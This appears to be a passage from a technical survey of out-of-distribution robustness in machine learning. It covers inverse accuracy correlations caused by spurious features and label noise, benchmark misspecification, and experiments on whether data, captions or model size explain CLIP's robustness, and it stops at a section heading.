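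- **Yearbook portraits.** The correlation was mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models.

The exception was a set of hospital records used to predict readmission, where the two accuracies mostly rose together.

Teney and colleagues also proved that such a trade-off can arise in simple linear regression. In their setup, a spurious feature equals the target plus noise, and only the amount of noise changes under the shift. Adding this feature always lowers the ID error, but if the noise changes enough, it also raises the OOD error, even though the feature's correlation with the target hasn't reversed. This happens because the model gives the feature a weight suited to the old noise level.

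They don't claim to know how common inverse correlations are, but they argue that more data from the same source is unlikely to prevent them, since it would contain the same correlations.

### Fitting noisy labels

Wrong labels in the training data can also turn the slope negative. The simplest experiment in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with added color. Small networks had to decide whether each digit was below five, and the digit's color partly predicted the answer. The experimenters randomly changed some of the training labels and trained each network until it fitted every label, including the wrong ones. They then tested the networks on digits with correct labels and a weaker link between color and label. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, OOD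 accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose.

Sanyal and colleagues found the same result on a larger scale with satellite images. They used a version of the data in which the region of the world was spuriously linked to the type of object, and added label noise with a probability of 0.5. They trained more than 400 networks of various depths and widths.

| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Relation of ID to OOD accuracy |
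|---|---|---|
| Clean | Complete | Positive |
| Noisy | Complete | Negative |
| Noisy | Incomplete | Positive, but weaker than with clean labels |

Incomplete fits came from stopping training early, stronger regularization (penalties that discourage complicated solutions), and narrower networks. Spurious correlation alone did not produce a negative slope here, and Sanyal and colleagues report evidence that noise alone did not either. This doesn't contradict the two-feature example, where a complete reversal is enough, because the shift in Colored MNIST only weakened the link between color and label.

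A network cannot fit a wrong training label using features that indicate the true class, because those features predict the correct label. It has to use irrelevant details of the particular example. When many labels are wrong, the network ends up giving a little weight to many irrelevant features. Each has almost no effect on in-distribution accuracy, but if a shift changes many of them at once, their combined effect can outweigh that of the relevant features.

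Sanyal and colleagues proved a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose a classifier uses k irrelevant features, with weights between τ and M in size. Let γ be how far the shift pushes these features against the weights on average, let σ measure how much the shift varies, and let C be the highest score that the classifier gives to any input. If kτγ is at least C, an input that it previously placed in the positive class crosses to the other side with a probability of at least

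1 − exp(−k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)).

For instance, suppose every weight is 0.1, with γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 2. With 40 irrelevant features, the formula guarantees nothing. With 60, at least 56 percent of such inputs cross over, and with 100, at least 98 percent do. The proof requires the shift to push against the classifier's weights, so it shows when the failure occurs but not how often real shifts meet that condition.

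More data can make the problem worse, because at a fixed rate of labelling errors, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to fit. In a linear simulation with noisy labels, Sanyal and colleagues found that adding examples raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy. Label errors are common in datasets gathered automatically from the web. Model size also matters because a larger network can more easily fit every label, but early stopping or regularization can prevent that at any size.

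### Can benchmarks with a positive line test for spurious features?

Despite these exceptions, models that are more accurate in the original setting also tend to be more accurate in the new one in most popular tests of distribution shift. This may mean that spurious features seldom do much harm in practice. But *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of these tests don't include shifts that would hurt models relying on spurious features.

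Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) recounts a medical example of a harmful feature, in which a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays learned to look for chest tubes. Doctors insert these tubes after diagnosing the condition, so a model that relies on them can miss patients who have not yet been diagnosed. Testing the model at another hospital will not expose the fault if most X-rays of collapsed lungs there also show tubes.

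A test can reveal reliance on a spurious feature only if the feature's link to the label changes enough. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper, states in words that the link must reverse or the feature must become much noisier relative to its signal. Salaudeen and colleagues derived necessary and sufficient conditions of this kind and proved that the strong positive linear relationship between accuracy in the original and new settings disappears when they hold. Most of the datasets they examined from DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used collections of such tests, still showed this relationship. By their standard, these datasets are misspecified, meaning that a model can use every correlation in its training data and still do well.

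The argument doesn't establish how often harmful shifts occur outside benchmarks. Even if the theorem is true, the benchmarks may show a line because real shifts are usually harmless. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that abruptly change which features occur together.

### Failures hidden by averaging

A benchmark can also show a positive overall correlation between ID and OOD accuracy while containing many examples on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such examples in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each model got right. They then used optimization to search for a subset of a given size on which ID and OOD accuracy were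 most negatively correlated, and checked the correlation on models not used in the search.

For chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole shifted test set but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, about 77 percent of the set. The table gives the largest subset on which the correlation was about −0.3 or lower.

| Shifted test set | Total examples | Subset with inverse correlation | Share (%) |
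|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41 |
| Objects in photographs from another dataset | 2,656 | 800 | 30 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27 |
| Wildlife photographs from another location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25 |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6 |

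The negative correlations also held in models that weren't used in the search, which suggests that the search didn't just find them by chance. They held even when the search used one family of architectures and the check used another, though their strength changed. Random subsets of images kept the positive correlation. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had correlations near zero, so the method wasn't just picking out hard images.

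It is less certain that spurious features cause the pattern. Systematically wrong test labels could also produce it, because better models would disagree with them more often. The chest X-ray subset does have some clinical coherence. Compared with the full set, it has a higher proportion of patients with certain conditions of the lining around the lungs and a different proportion of images with medical support devices. Nobody has identified the features responsible in the tissue slides.

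*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) shows the effect of averaging in a text-classification task with a known spurious cue. It compares standard training with invariant risk minimization, which favors features whose link to the label stays the same across training environments.

| Test condition | Standard training (accuracy) | Invariant risk minimization (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 0.759 | 0.716 |
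| Cue agrees with the label | 0.870 | 0.726 |
| Cue contradicts the label | 0.574 | 0.671 |

With each condition weighted equally, standard training scores higher, at 0.734 versus 0.704. It gains more where the cue helps than it loses where the cue misleads, so the average doesn't show that it relies more on the cue.

When Salaudeen and colleagues tested zero-shot image-text models on their subsets, the correlations between ID and OOD accuracy were positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against taking this as evidence of robustness to spurious features, because the models may have trained on both the ID and the OOD images, or on neither.

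A positive line on ordinary shifts is therefore weak evidence about how models will perform when a cue stops predicting the label. Models that use the cue and models that ignore it can lie on the same line as long as the cue keeps working, as they do in the two-feature example when only the noise changes. Similarly, an agent that has learned to run to the end of the level, rather than to collect the coin, will do well on new and harder levels if the coin is still at the end. The experiments in which deeper networks stayed on the line also cannot show that size has no effect on reliance on spurious features, because those shifts were poorly suited to detecting such an effect.

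## What made image-text models robust?

Models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a close remake of ImageNet's test set. The CLIP models that Radford and colleagues introduced in 2021 lose only about 6 points. Fang and colleagues point out that several years of work on training methods had produced no comparable improvement. Researchers therefore wanted to know which of the many differences between CLIP and earlier models was responsible.

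CLIP's advantage is larger on less familiar kinds of picture. The best CLIP model has the same ImageNet accuracy as ResNet-101, an ordinary ImageNet classifier, so the two are easy to compare. In the slides for their conference talk, Fang and colleagues show CLIP ahead by 6 points on ImageNet-V2, 51 on ImageNet-R, 40 on ObjectNet, 35 on ImageNet-Sketch and 74 on ImageNet-A. The ImageNet-A gap somewhat overstates CLIP's advantage, because ResNet-101 is a deeper version of the network whose errors were used to select that test set's images. Even without ImageNet-A, the gaps are far too large to be ordinary variation between models.

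### Small and large CLIP models share a line

Radford and colleagues trained eight CLIP models. Five were ResNets and three were vision transformers, a newer type of network that cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. When the team plotted accuracy under natural shifts against ImageNet accuracy, every zero-shot CLIP model was well above the line for ImageNet classifiers, and the CLIP models followed a second, higher line. Larger CLIP models were further along this second line, so size improved accuracy on both axes without adding effective robustness.

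Small CLIP models also have about as much of an advantage on ImageNet-V2 as the best one, according to a rough calculation using the line that Recht and colleagues fitted to ImageNet classifiers. In *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) report that the CLIP model built on ResNet-50, one of the smallest, scored 59.8 percent on ImageNet. The line predicts 46.2 percent on ImageNet-V2, but the model scored 52.5, a lead of 6.3 points. A small vision transformer had a lead of 5.7 points. The best CLIP model's lead over ResNet-101 is about 6 points.

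In another experiment, Radford and colleagues kept the best CLIP model's image encoder fixed and fitted a simple classifier to its features using ImageNet's labelled training images. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4 percent, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly. Accuracy dropped by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet, and rose noticeably only on ImageNet-V2. The model lost most of its effective robustness even though its image encoder had the same size and parameters, so having a large network was not enough to preserve the advantage.

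However, all eight models used the same private dataset. Their shared line shows that size made little difference to effective robustness given that dataset, but it can't show what gave the models their advantage over ImageNet classifiers.

### The same pictures with and without captions

The most obvious difference between CLIP and earlier classifiers is language, but CLIP also trained on different pictures, so comparing it with an ordinary classifier doesn't isolate the effect of captions. It is reasonable to expect captions to teach a model more robust features, because a caption can mention an object's parts, setting and style, while an ImageNet label only names a class.

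To separate them, Fang and colleagues needed pictures that had both a caption and a class label. They built ImageNet-Captions by recovering the text that originally accompanied ImageNet's photographs. Many of the photographs came from Flickr, and an older ImageNet release listed their web addresses. The team selected the Flickr addresses that belonged to ImageNet's 1,000 standard classes and looked up each picture's title, description and tags. One picture of a payphone, for example, is titled "A Phone Call at Night". After removing profane text and images that weren't in the standard training set, they had 463,622 images. The class name appears in the text for 94 percent of them.

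They then trained two kinds of model on these images. CLIP models learned to match each image with its original text. Classifiers, which used the same ResNet-50 image encoder with an added output layer, learned to predict the class label. If captions made models robust, the CLIP models should have had higher OOD accuracy than the classifiers at the same ImageNet accuracy.

The caption-trained model was much less accurate overall, so the fair comparison is with classifiers trained on only part of the images. The table gives accuracies in percent.

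| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 30% of the images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Captions, all images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels, 40% of the images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Labels, all images | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |

The caption-trained model scores between the models in the first and third rows on ImageNet. Compared with what their results would predict, it does slightly worse on three of the shifted sets and about two points better on ObjectNet. It does not show a lead like that of OpenAI's CLIP models.

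A text encoder trained on fewer than half a million captions may have learned too little language for a fair test, so Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP model, which had already learned from 400 million pairs. ImageNet accuracy rose to 35.6 percent when they continued to train this encoder and to 38.3 percent when they left it unchanged. Effective robustness did not increase in either case.

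Replacing the original text with a plain template such as "A photo of a payphone" raised ImageNet accuracy from 31.5 to 50.5 percent, close to the 48.7 percent of the classifier trained on labels. The extra detail in real captions made the classes harder to learn, at least with this few images. The templates did not change robustness.

The comparison is limited because all these models are weak compared with CLIP, and language might help only after training on many more captions. Still, if captions were the main cause of robustness, training with them on the same pictures should have shown some sign of an advantage.

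### Robustness without a text encoder

In the next experiment, Fang and colleagues reversed the approach by starting with pictures on which CLIP training does produce robust models and removing most of the language. They used YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr pictures that was also part of OpenAI's training data for CLIP.

Their alternative method first trains a vision transformer on the pictures alone using SimCLR, which makes randomly altered copies of each picture and trains the network to give copies of the same picture similar vectors. The method then labels a picture with an ImageNet class if its title or description contains the name of exactly one such class, and leaves the picture out otherwise. For example, a caption about Muchelney church and the ruins of its abbey produces the label "church". Only 11.4 percent of the pictures, about 1.7 million, received a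 label, and the researchers fine-tuned the network on these.

CLIP training on the full collection gave 37.9 percent accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 19.9 percent under distribution shift. The version without a language model got 35.7 and 18.8 percent. Each model kept about 53 percent of its ImageNet accuracy under shift, and the two had similar effective robustness.

Together, the two experiments fill in a simple grid.

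| Training pictures | Learning without a language model | Learning from captions |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Little effective robustness | Little effective robustness |
| YFCC | Effective robustness | Effective robustness |

Changing the pictures affected robustness in both columns, but adding captions had no effect in either row. Fang and colleagues conclude that language helps indirectly. Captions let developers train on a very wide range of pictures without paying anyone to label them consistently, and that range produces the robustness.

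The second method still uses some language, since its labels come from captions, but the word search discards nearly everything in a caption except the object's name. The method also depends heavily on its first step. Without that step, a network trained from scratch on the labelled pictures reached only 5.7 percent on ImageNet, too low for a useful comparison. The experiment therefore shows that a rich text encoder isn't necessary if the network can learn from the pictures in some other way.

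### Prompts, the contrastive loss and the number of examples

Language could also have improved robustness through the prompts that describe each class. Fang and colleagues tested more than a hundred prompt variations on one trained CLIP model, changing the wording, adding synonyms for class names, using between 1 and 80 templates at once, and surrounding the class names with random words. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Mixing CLIP's predictions with random guesses had the same effect.

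The choice of class names can matter more when two datasets define their classes differently. One of the video datasets that Radford and colleagues used has a "person" class, but ImageNet does not. To test an ImageNet classifier on that dataset, they had to count its predictions of "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver" as "person". CLIP can use "person" as a class name directly. Giving CLIP each dataset's own class names raised average effective robustness by 5 points, mostly through large gains on a few datasets. This is a practical benefit of language, but it comes from better-matched class names and leaves the image encoder unchanged. It does not explain CLIP's lead on the other datasets.

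The contrastive loss was another possible source of robustness. Fang and colleagues examined several models trained on ImageNet pictures with related self-supervised methods, including SimCLR, and found little or no effective robustness. MAE, a newer method that isn't contrastive, did somewhat better but remained far below CLIP. Fang and colleagues could not explain that improvement, so the training method may still contribute to robustness on some shifts.

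To rule out the number of training examples as the cause of robustness, they relied on the random-subset experiments of Taori and colleagues and Miller and colleagues instead of running a new test. That argument is limited by the range of dataset sizes in those experiments, because CLIP had more than 300 times as many training images as ImageNet.

Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models, some trained on 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion image-text pairs from LAION, an open collection gathered from the web. They grouped ImageNet's test images by features such as an unusual pose or background, and compared each model's accuracy on each group with its overall accuracy. Models trained on the three LAION subsets followed the same trend, despite the 25-fold difference in data size. Models trained on OpenAI's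 private data followed a different trend, so the source of the data mattered.

Models trained on LAION did better on objects with unusual shapes, while models trained on OpenAI's data did better on unusual backgrounds and poses. CLIP models as a whole were more robust than ImageNet classifiers on six of the ten features but less robust on poses and partly visible objects. CLIP's robustness therefore varies by feature, and broad data does not raise it on all of them.

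Tu and colleagues also found that CLIP models with convolutional encoders tended to be more robust than those with vision transformers when three-dimensional effects were added, such as fog that thickens with distance. The advantage grew as the effects became stronger. These shifts are synthetic, so the result doesn't contradict the common line on natural shifts, but it shows that architecture can affect robustness to some shifts even when the data source is the same.

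Fang and colleagues did not include model size among the factors they tested, and credited Radford and colleagues with having ruled it out. Their results do contain one small comparison. A ResNet-18 trained on all of ImageNet-Captions scored 40.5 percent on ImageNet, about the same as the 41.2 percent scored by a ResNet-50 trained on 60 percent of the images. The smaller network did about two points better on both ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. One pair can't settle much, but it doesn't support the idea that a larger network is more robust at equal accuracy.

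### Why the most robust models are also large

Model size contributed little to robustness in the experiments above, but a survey of finished models can easily give the opposite impression. Feuer and colleagues compared more than two hundred image classifiers to see what the most robust ones had in common. They counted a model as robust if it had at least 75 percent accuracy on ImageNet and kept at least 90 percent of that accuracy under shift.

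Three models met this standard for natural shifts: the large CLIP vision transformer, ALIGN and BASIC. All three had learned to match images with text, used at least 400 million examples, had large image encoders, and trained long enough to reach high accuracy. Among the models Feuer and colleagues studied, all those with these four properties were robust and no others were. They call model capacity "crucial".

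Only three models succeeded, and all of them share all four properties, so the survey can't show how much each property contributes. The definition also favors large models, because a small CLIP model that never reaches 75 percent on ImageNet can't count as robust, however little accuracy it loses.

The second part of the definition has a similar problem, because models further along the ordinary line keep a larger share of their accuracy. On the line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNet-V2, a model with 60 percent accuracy on ImageNet keeps 77 percent of that accuracy on ImageNet-V2, and a model with 80 percent keeps 86 percent, though neither has any effective robustness. Higher accuracy alone should therefore account for some of the improvement from small to large CLIP models in the survey.

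The survey does include useful evidence against size as a sufficient cause:

| Model | Trained on image-text pairs | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Share of accuracy kept under natural shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | No | 73.3 | 42.3 |
| SEER, about 10 billion parameters | No | 85.8 | 67.8 |
| CLIP with ResNet-50 | Yes | 59.8 | 70.7 |
| CLIP with a small vision transformer | Yes | 63.3 | 76.7 |
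| CLIP with a large vision transformer | Yes | 75.5 | 93.8 |

SEER, a very large network trained on a billion images without captions, was much more accurate on ImageNet than CLIP with a ResNet-50, but it kept a smaller share of its accuracy under distribution shift. This isn't a controlled test of size, since the two models also differ in their data and training methods. But it does show that a very large model trained on a great deal of data isn't necessarily as robust as CLIP.

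None of the models met the 90 percent standard on artificial shifts such as blur and noise. The large CLIP model kept 67.6 percent of its accuracy on these shifts, while the best ImageNet classifier in the survey kept 81.9 percent. Image-text training gave models no reliable advantage on artificial shifts.

A scaling study gives better evidence about size because its models were trained with the same method on known data. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models of several sizes on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION pairs. They also varied how many examples they trained each model on, counting repeats. Accuracy on ImageNet and its five shifted versions rose as they increased model size, dataset size and the number of training examples together.

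The three factors limited one another. When a small vision transformer was trained on 13 billion examples, counting repeats, moving from 400 million to 2 billion distinct pairs lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 63.2 to 62.5 percent. When it was trained on 34 billion examples, the same change raised accuracy from 64.1 to 66.5 percent. A researcher who tested only the shorter training run could have wrongly concluded that more data was useless. Similarly, a model may be too small to benefit from data that would help a larger one.

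Cherti and colleagues observe that gains on the shifted sets closely tracked gains on ImageNet, and they leave an analysis that controls for accuracy to future work. Comparing models of different sizes in their published results that happened to reach nearly the same ImageNet accuracy gives a rough version of that analysis. In the model names below, B and L mean base and large, and the number is the width of each image patch in pixels.

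| Model | Parameters (millions) | Distinct pairs (millions) | Examples seen (billions) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average over five shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 150 | 80 | 34 | 61.3 | 49.3 |
| L/14 | 428 | 80 | 3 | 61.1 | 48.3 |
| B/16 | 150 | 400 | 34 | 69.0 | 57.1 |
| L/14 | 428 | 400 | 3 | 69.3 | 57.5 |
| B/32 | 151 | 400 | 34 | 64.1 | 50.1 |
| L/14 | 428 | 80 | 13 | 64.0 | 52.2 |

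In the first two pairs, a model with nearly three times as many parameters has about the same accuracy under shift, once slightly lower and once slightly higher. In the third pair, the larger model is two points more accurate, but its patches are also much smaller, so it can process finer detail. Patch size seems to matter even when the number of parameters is the same. One B/16 model with 67.0 percent accuracy on ImageNet averaged 54.9 percent on the shifted sets, while a B/32 model with 66.5 percent on ImageNet averaged 52.5 percent.

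These comparisons are imperfect because the smaller model always had to train longer to match the larger one, and longer training may itself add a little robustness. With 80 million image-text pairs, the B/32 model had the same ImageNet accuracy after 13 and 34 billion examples, but its average accuracy under shift rose from 42.2 to 43.0 percent. Longer training could therefore mask an advantage of a few points for larger models. But CLIP's lead over ResNet-101 on the same five test sets averages about 41 points, so a few points would explain only a small part of it.

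The data source had a clearer effect on how much extra scale helped. Cherti and colleagues fitted curves in which error falls as a power of total training compute. Under distribution shift, the exponent was −0.24 for OpenAI's models and −0.13 for the models trained on LAION. Ten times as much compute would therefore cut error by about 42 percent for OpenAI's models and 26 percent for the LAION models. On ImageNet itself, the corresponding reductions were 31 and 22 percent.

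The two groups had the same architectures and nearly the same training procedure, so Cherti and colleagues suspect that the data explain the difference. However, OpenAI's curve depends on only three models, and its dataset is private, so nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison with new sizes. The result still suggests how to reconcile the survey with the experiments: size helps a model learn from its training data, and the data determine how much that learning helps on a particular shift.

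### What counts as in-distribution for CLIP?

All of these comparisons treat ImageNet as the familiar distribution, but a zero-shot CLIP model was never trained on ImageNet's labelled training set. ImageNet is therefore already a somewhat unfamiliar distribution for CLIP, whose accuracy there may be lower than on images like those it was trained on. If so, the baseline will predict too low an accuracy on the shifted sets, and CLIP will appear more robust than it is.

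Shi and colleagues tested this by changing the reference test set. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted set. They also made a second ordinary test set from YFCC pictures held out of training, and took its labels from the accompanying text.

In a plot of ImageNet-V2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models were generally above the ImageNet models, as in the earlier studies. In a plot of ImageNet-V2 accuracy against YFCC accuracy, the ImageNet models were mostly above the YFCC models. Each group looked more robust when the reference test came from the other group's training data. The models and their ImageNet-V2 accuracy were the same in both plots, so neither plot alone can show which group is more robust.

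Their solution is to predict OOD accuracy from both reference tests. If x is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and y its accuracy on the YFCC test, the prediction β(x, y) satisfies

logit(β(x, y)) = wₓ · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b,

where the logit is the same rescaling of accuracy as before, and a regression over many models determines the weights wₓ and w_y and the constant b. Effective robustness becomes

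ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc₁(f), acc₂(f)),

with acc₁ and acc₂ as the accuracies on the two reference tests. The baseline is now a plane instead of a line.

Suppose, for example, that both weights are 0.6 and b is −0.5. Two models each have 60 percent accuracy on ImageNet, but one gets 40 percent on YFCC and the other gets 75 percent. The plane predicts OOD accuracies of 37.8 and 59.9 percent. If the models score exactly that, both have zero effective robustness under the new measure. But the second would look 22 points more robust than the first if we judged them by ImageNet accuracy alone.

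To fit the plane, Shi and colleagues trained models on each dataset, on random fractions of it, and on mixtures of the two. They did the same for ImageNet and a 15-million-pair sample of LAION. The table gives the average effective robustness over four shifted sets, in percentage points.

| Models | Using ImageNet accuracy only | Using both reference tests |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, compared with YFCC | −1.57 | 0.07 |
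| YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet, compared with LAION | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

These baselines were fitted to all the models together, so ImageNet models can fall below zero, and the gap between the two groups is more informative than either number alone. The gap shrinks from 4.2 points to 0.7 for YFCC and from 11.0 points to almost nothing for LAION.

The plane also predicts accuracy much better. For models trained on ImageNet, LAION or both, ImageNet accuracy alone accounted for only 22 percent of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy on the logit scale. Adding LAION accuracy raised this to 98 percent. The models included ResNets of different depths and vision transformers of several sizes. The plane uses no information about size, yet its average error was only 0.5 to 2.4 points, depending on the shifted set, which suggests that size had little separate effect in this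 collection.

Shi and colleagues also tested publicly available CLIP models that were trained on the larger LAION-400M dataset and not used to fit the plane. Applying the plane to these models reduced their effective robustness from 39.8 points to 7.5 on ImageNet-R, which is still substantial, and from 38.9 points to −1.3 on ImageNet-Sketch. This extends the plane well beyond the 15 million pairs behind most of the fit, so the remaining gain on ImageNet-R could reflect either real robustness or an extrapolation error.

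### What is left of the claim that data is the cause?

The claim that CLIP is robust because of its data can mean two things, and the objection of Shi and colleagues affects them differently. It may mean only that, among models of equal ImageNet accuracy, changing the training images raises accuracy on the shifted test sets. That claim still holds, because the grid of experiments by Fang and colleagues supports it and Shi and colleagues find the same difference when they use ImageNet as the only reference.

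The evidence is much weaker for another possible reading of the claim, that diverse data give a model a general ability to cope with unfamiliar conditions. If broad training had produced such an ability, CLIP models should have kept more of their accuracy than ImageNet models even after accounting for performance on both training distributions, but they mostly did not. A simpler explanation is that CLIP models had learned more about the kinds of pictures in the shifted tests.

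The two-reference measure also has a weakness. LAION contains a wide variety of web images, so a LAION test may measure some of the skill needed for sketches and cartoons. Controlling for LAION accuracy would then remove part of the advantage the researchers want to explain. Shi and colleagues assume that the two reference sets are closer to each other than to the shifted sets, and they acknowledge that the shifted sets may now be familiar to models trained on so much data.

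Their method also requires a test set from each model's training distribution. The original CLIP models prompted the question, but their training data are private, so nobody outside OpenAI can make such a test set and check the objection on them directly. The results for YFCC and LAION make it plausible that the same explanation applies to CLIP.

CLIP's lead on drawings may depend on having seen drawings in training. That may not matter much to someone who needs to classify drawings, since a model trained on broad web data will probably do better than an ImageNet model either way. But it makes the lead weak evidence for predicting performance under a shift that the training data do not cover.

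Model size explains little of CLIP's lead in robustness. Larger models trained on the same data were more accurate, but at equal ImageNet accuracy they gained at most a few points under distribution shift. The evidence for training data is stronger. YFCC and LAION differ from ImageNet in how people chose the pictures, which objects and styles appear, and how often each one occurs. Replacing one dataset with another changes all of these at once, so it can't show which difference mattered.

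## Which property of the training data does the work?

Training on web collections could make models more robust than training on ImageNet for several reasons. Web collections cover a wider range of subjects and styles. Their images and captions may be better for teaching a model what objects look like. They may also contain the kinds of pictures that were supposed to appear only in the shifted test sets.

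These explanations lead to different predictions. If breadth helps, adding another source should make a model more robust even to unplanned shifts. If quality helps, a small, carefully curated dataset could match a huge one. If the models have just encountered the test conditions during training, their advantage on drawings should disappear when drawings are removed from the training data.

### Six web sources, alone and mixed

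For *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on image-text pairs from six sources: Flickr (the YFCC collection), Reddit, Wikipedia, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and two general web scrapes, LAION and Conceptual Captions. They used 5 to 15 million pairs from each source, and every model had a ResNet-50 image encoder.

No source was the most robust on every shift. On ImageNet-V2, models from all six sources followed the same line. Models trained on Shutterstock pictures did best on sketches, while models trained on Reddit pictures did best on ObjectNet, which contains household objects photographed at odd angles. On ImageNet-R, models trained on either of the two general scrapes or on Shutterstock did much better than the rest. Carefully curated sources such as Wikipedia did not reliably produce more robust models than sources with minimal filtering.

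Mixing two data sources did not combine their strengths. Nguyen and colleagues trained models on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, and the resulting line fell between the lines for YFCC alone and LAION alone. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one to the other. Using all 30 million pairs gave nearly the same line as the half-and-half mixture of 15 million, as did averaging the outputs of two separately trained models.

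Their explanation uses linear classifiers. Each training source corresponds to a direction, the one that a classifier's weights approach as the data increase, and each test set has a direction of its own. On the probit scale, the slope of the line is

slope = (cos(source, OOD test) · ρ_OOD) / (cos(source, ID test) · ρ_ID),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two directions and ρ measures how strong the signal is relative to the noise in each test. The number of training examples cancels out, which is why more data from one source moves a model along its line without changing the line.

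Suppose both tests have the same ρ and the OOD direction is 60 degrees away from the ID direction. A source that points along the ID direction has a slope of 0.5, and a second source, halfway between the ID and OOD directions, has a slope of 1. An equal mixture of the two points 15 degrees from the ID direction and has a slope of 0.73. At 84.1 percent ID accuracy, OOD accuracy is 69.1 percent for the first source, 84.1 percent for the second and 76.8 percent for the mixture. The mixture has a wider range of training data than either source, but it is less robust than the second source.

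This suggests that broadening the data doesn't always help. In the model, robustness depends on how closely the average of the training data aligns with the test data. But a mixture does better than the worse source, so it may be a sensible choice for a developer who doesn't know which shift to expect. Since all six sources were already broad, the experiment doesn't show what happens when a source adds a kind of picture that the others lack.

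### Can a small dataset match a huge one?

In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier on 2.4 million labelled images. It roughly matched the accuracy and robustness of a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million image-text pairs. The comparison covered only 100 of ImageNet's classes.

The images came from JANuS, which combines ImageNet photographs with pictures of the same 100 classes from OpenImages (another labelled photo collection), LAION and YFCC. The table compares several of the ResNet-50 classifiers. The last column shows each one's average accuracy across ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

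| Training data | Images (approx.) | Accuracy on ImageNet photographs (%) | Average under shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, the 100 tested classes | 120,000 | 87.0 | 42.4 |
| The same, plus OpenImages | 240,000 | 90.4 | 51.1 |
| ImageNet, all 1,000 classes | 1.2 million | 95.6 | 50.5 |
| JANuS | 1.2 million | 90.8 | 65.5 |
| JANuS with more of YFCC | 2.4 million | 92.7 | 70.2 |
| Full ImageNet collection, 21,000 categories | 12 million | 93.9 | 53.8 |

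At 1.2 million images, the JANuS model was less accurate than the ImageNet model on ordinary photographs but 15 points more accurate under distribution shift. The model trained on ten times as much ImageNet data was also far less accurate than the JANuS model under shift, so the number of images wasn't the deciding factor.

People labelled only the ImageNet and OpenImages parts of JANuS, which make up about a tenth of its 2.4 million images, going by the sizes in the table. Software labelled the rest, so label quality may not explain the result. JANuS had other advantages too. All its images show the 100 tested classes, while ImageNet's are spread over 1,000, and its web images probably include drawings. The result shows that a narrow task doesn't require hundreds of millions of examples, but not whether good labels or relevant images made the difference.

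In these experiments, adding parameters generally raised accuracy under shift, but the gain was limited on small datasets, and with 120,000 images or fewer, accuracy could fall. Feuer and colleagues also surveyed more than 650 existing models. Of the 100 most robust, 54 had over 100 million parameters, although only 86 models in the survey were that large. They measured robustness in the survey as accuracy under shift, so the results don't show whether large models do better than their ID accuracy predicts.

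Architecture may matter more than earlier work on linear trends suggested. With training only on ImageNet, VOLO, a recent design, scored 55 percent on sketches, compared with 25 percent for VGG-16, a much older network. Feuer and colleagues report that the gain was out of proportion to the difference in ordinary accuracy, and that the linear trend no longer holds for every shift and every model.

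Another way to improve quality is to filter a noisy source. LAION, for example, leaves out pairs whose image and text matched poorly according to one of OpenAI's CLIP models. Nguyen and colleagues proved in their linear model that filtering with a more robust model can pass on that model's robustness but not add to it, because the new line moves toward the filtering model's line but never past it.

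### What informative captions could add

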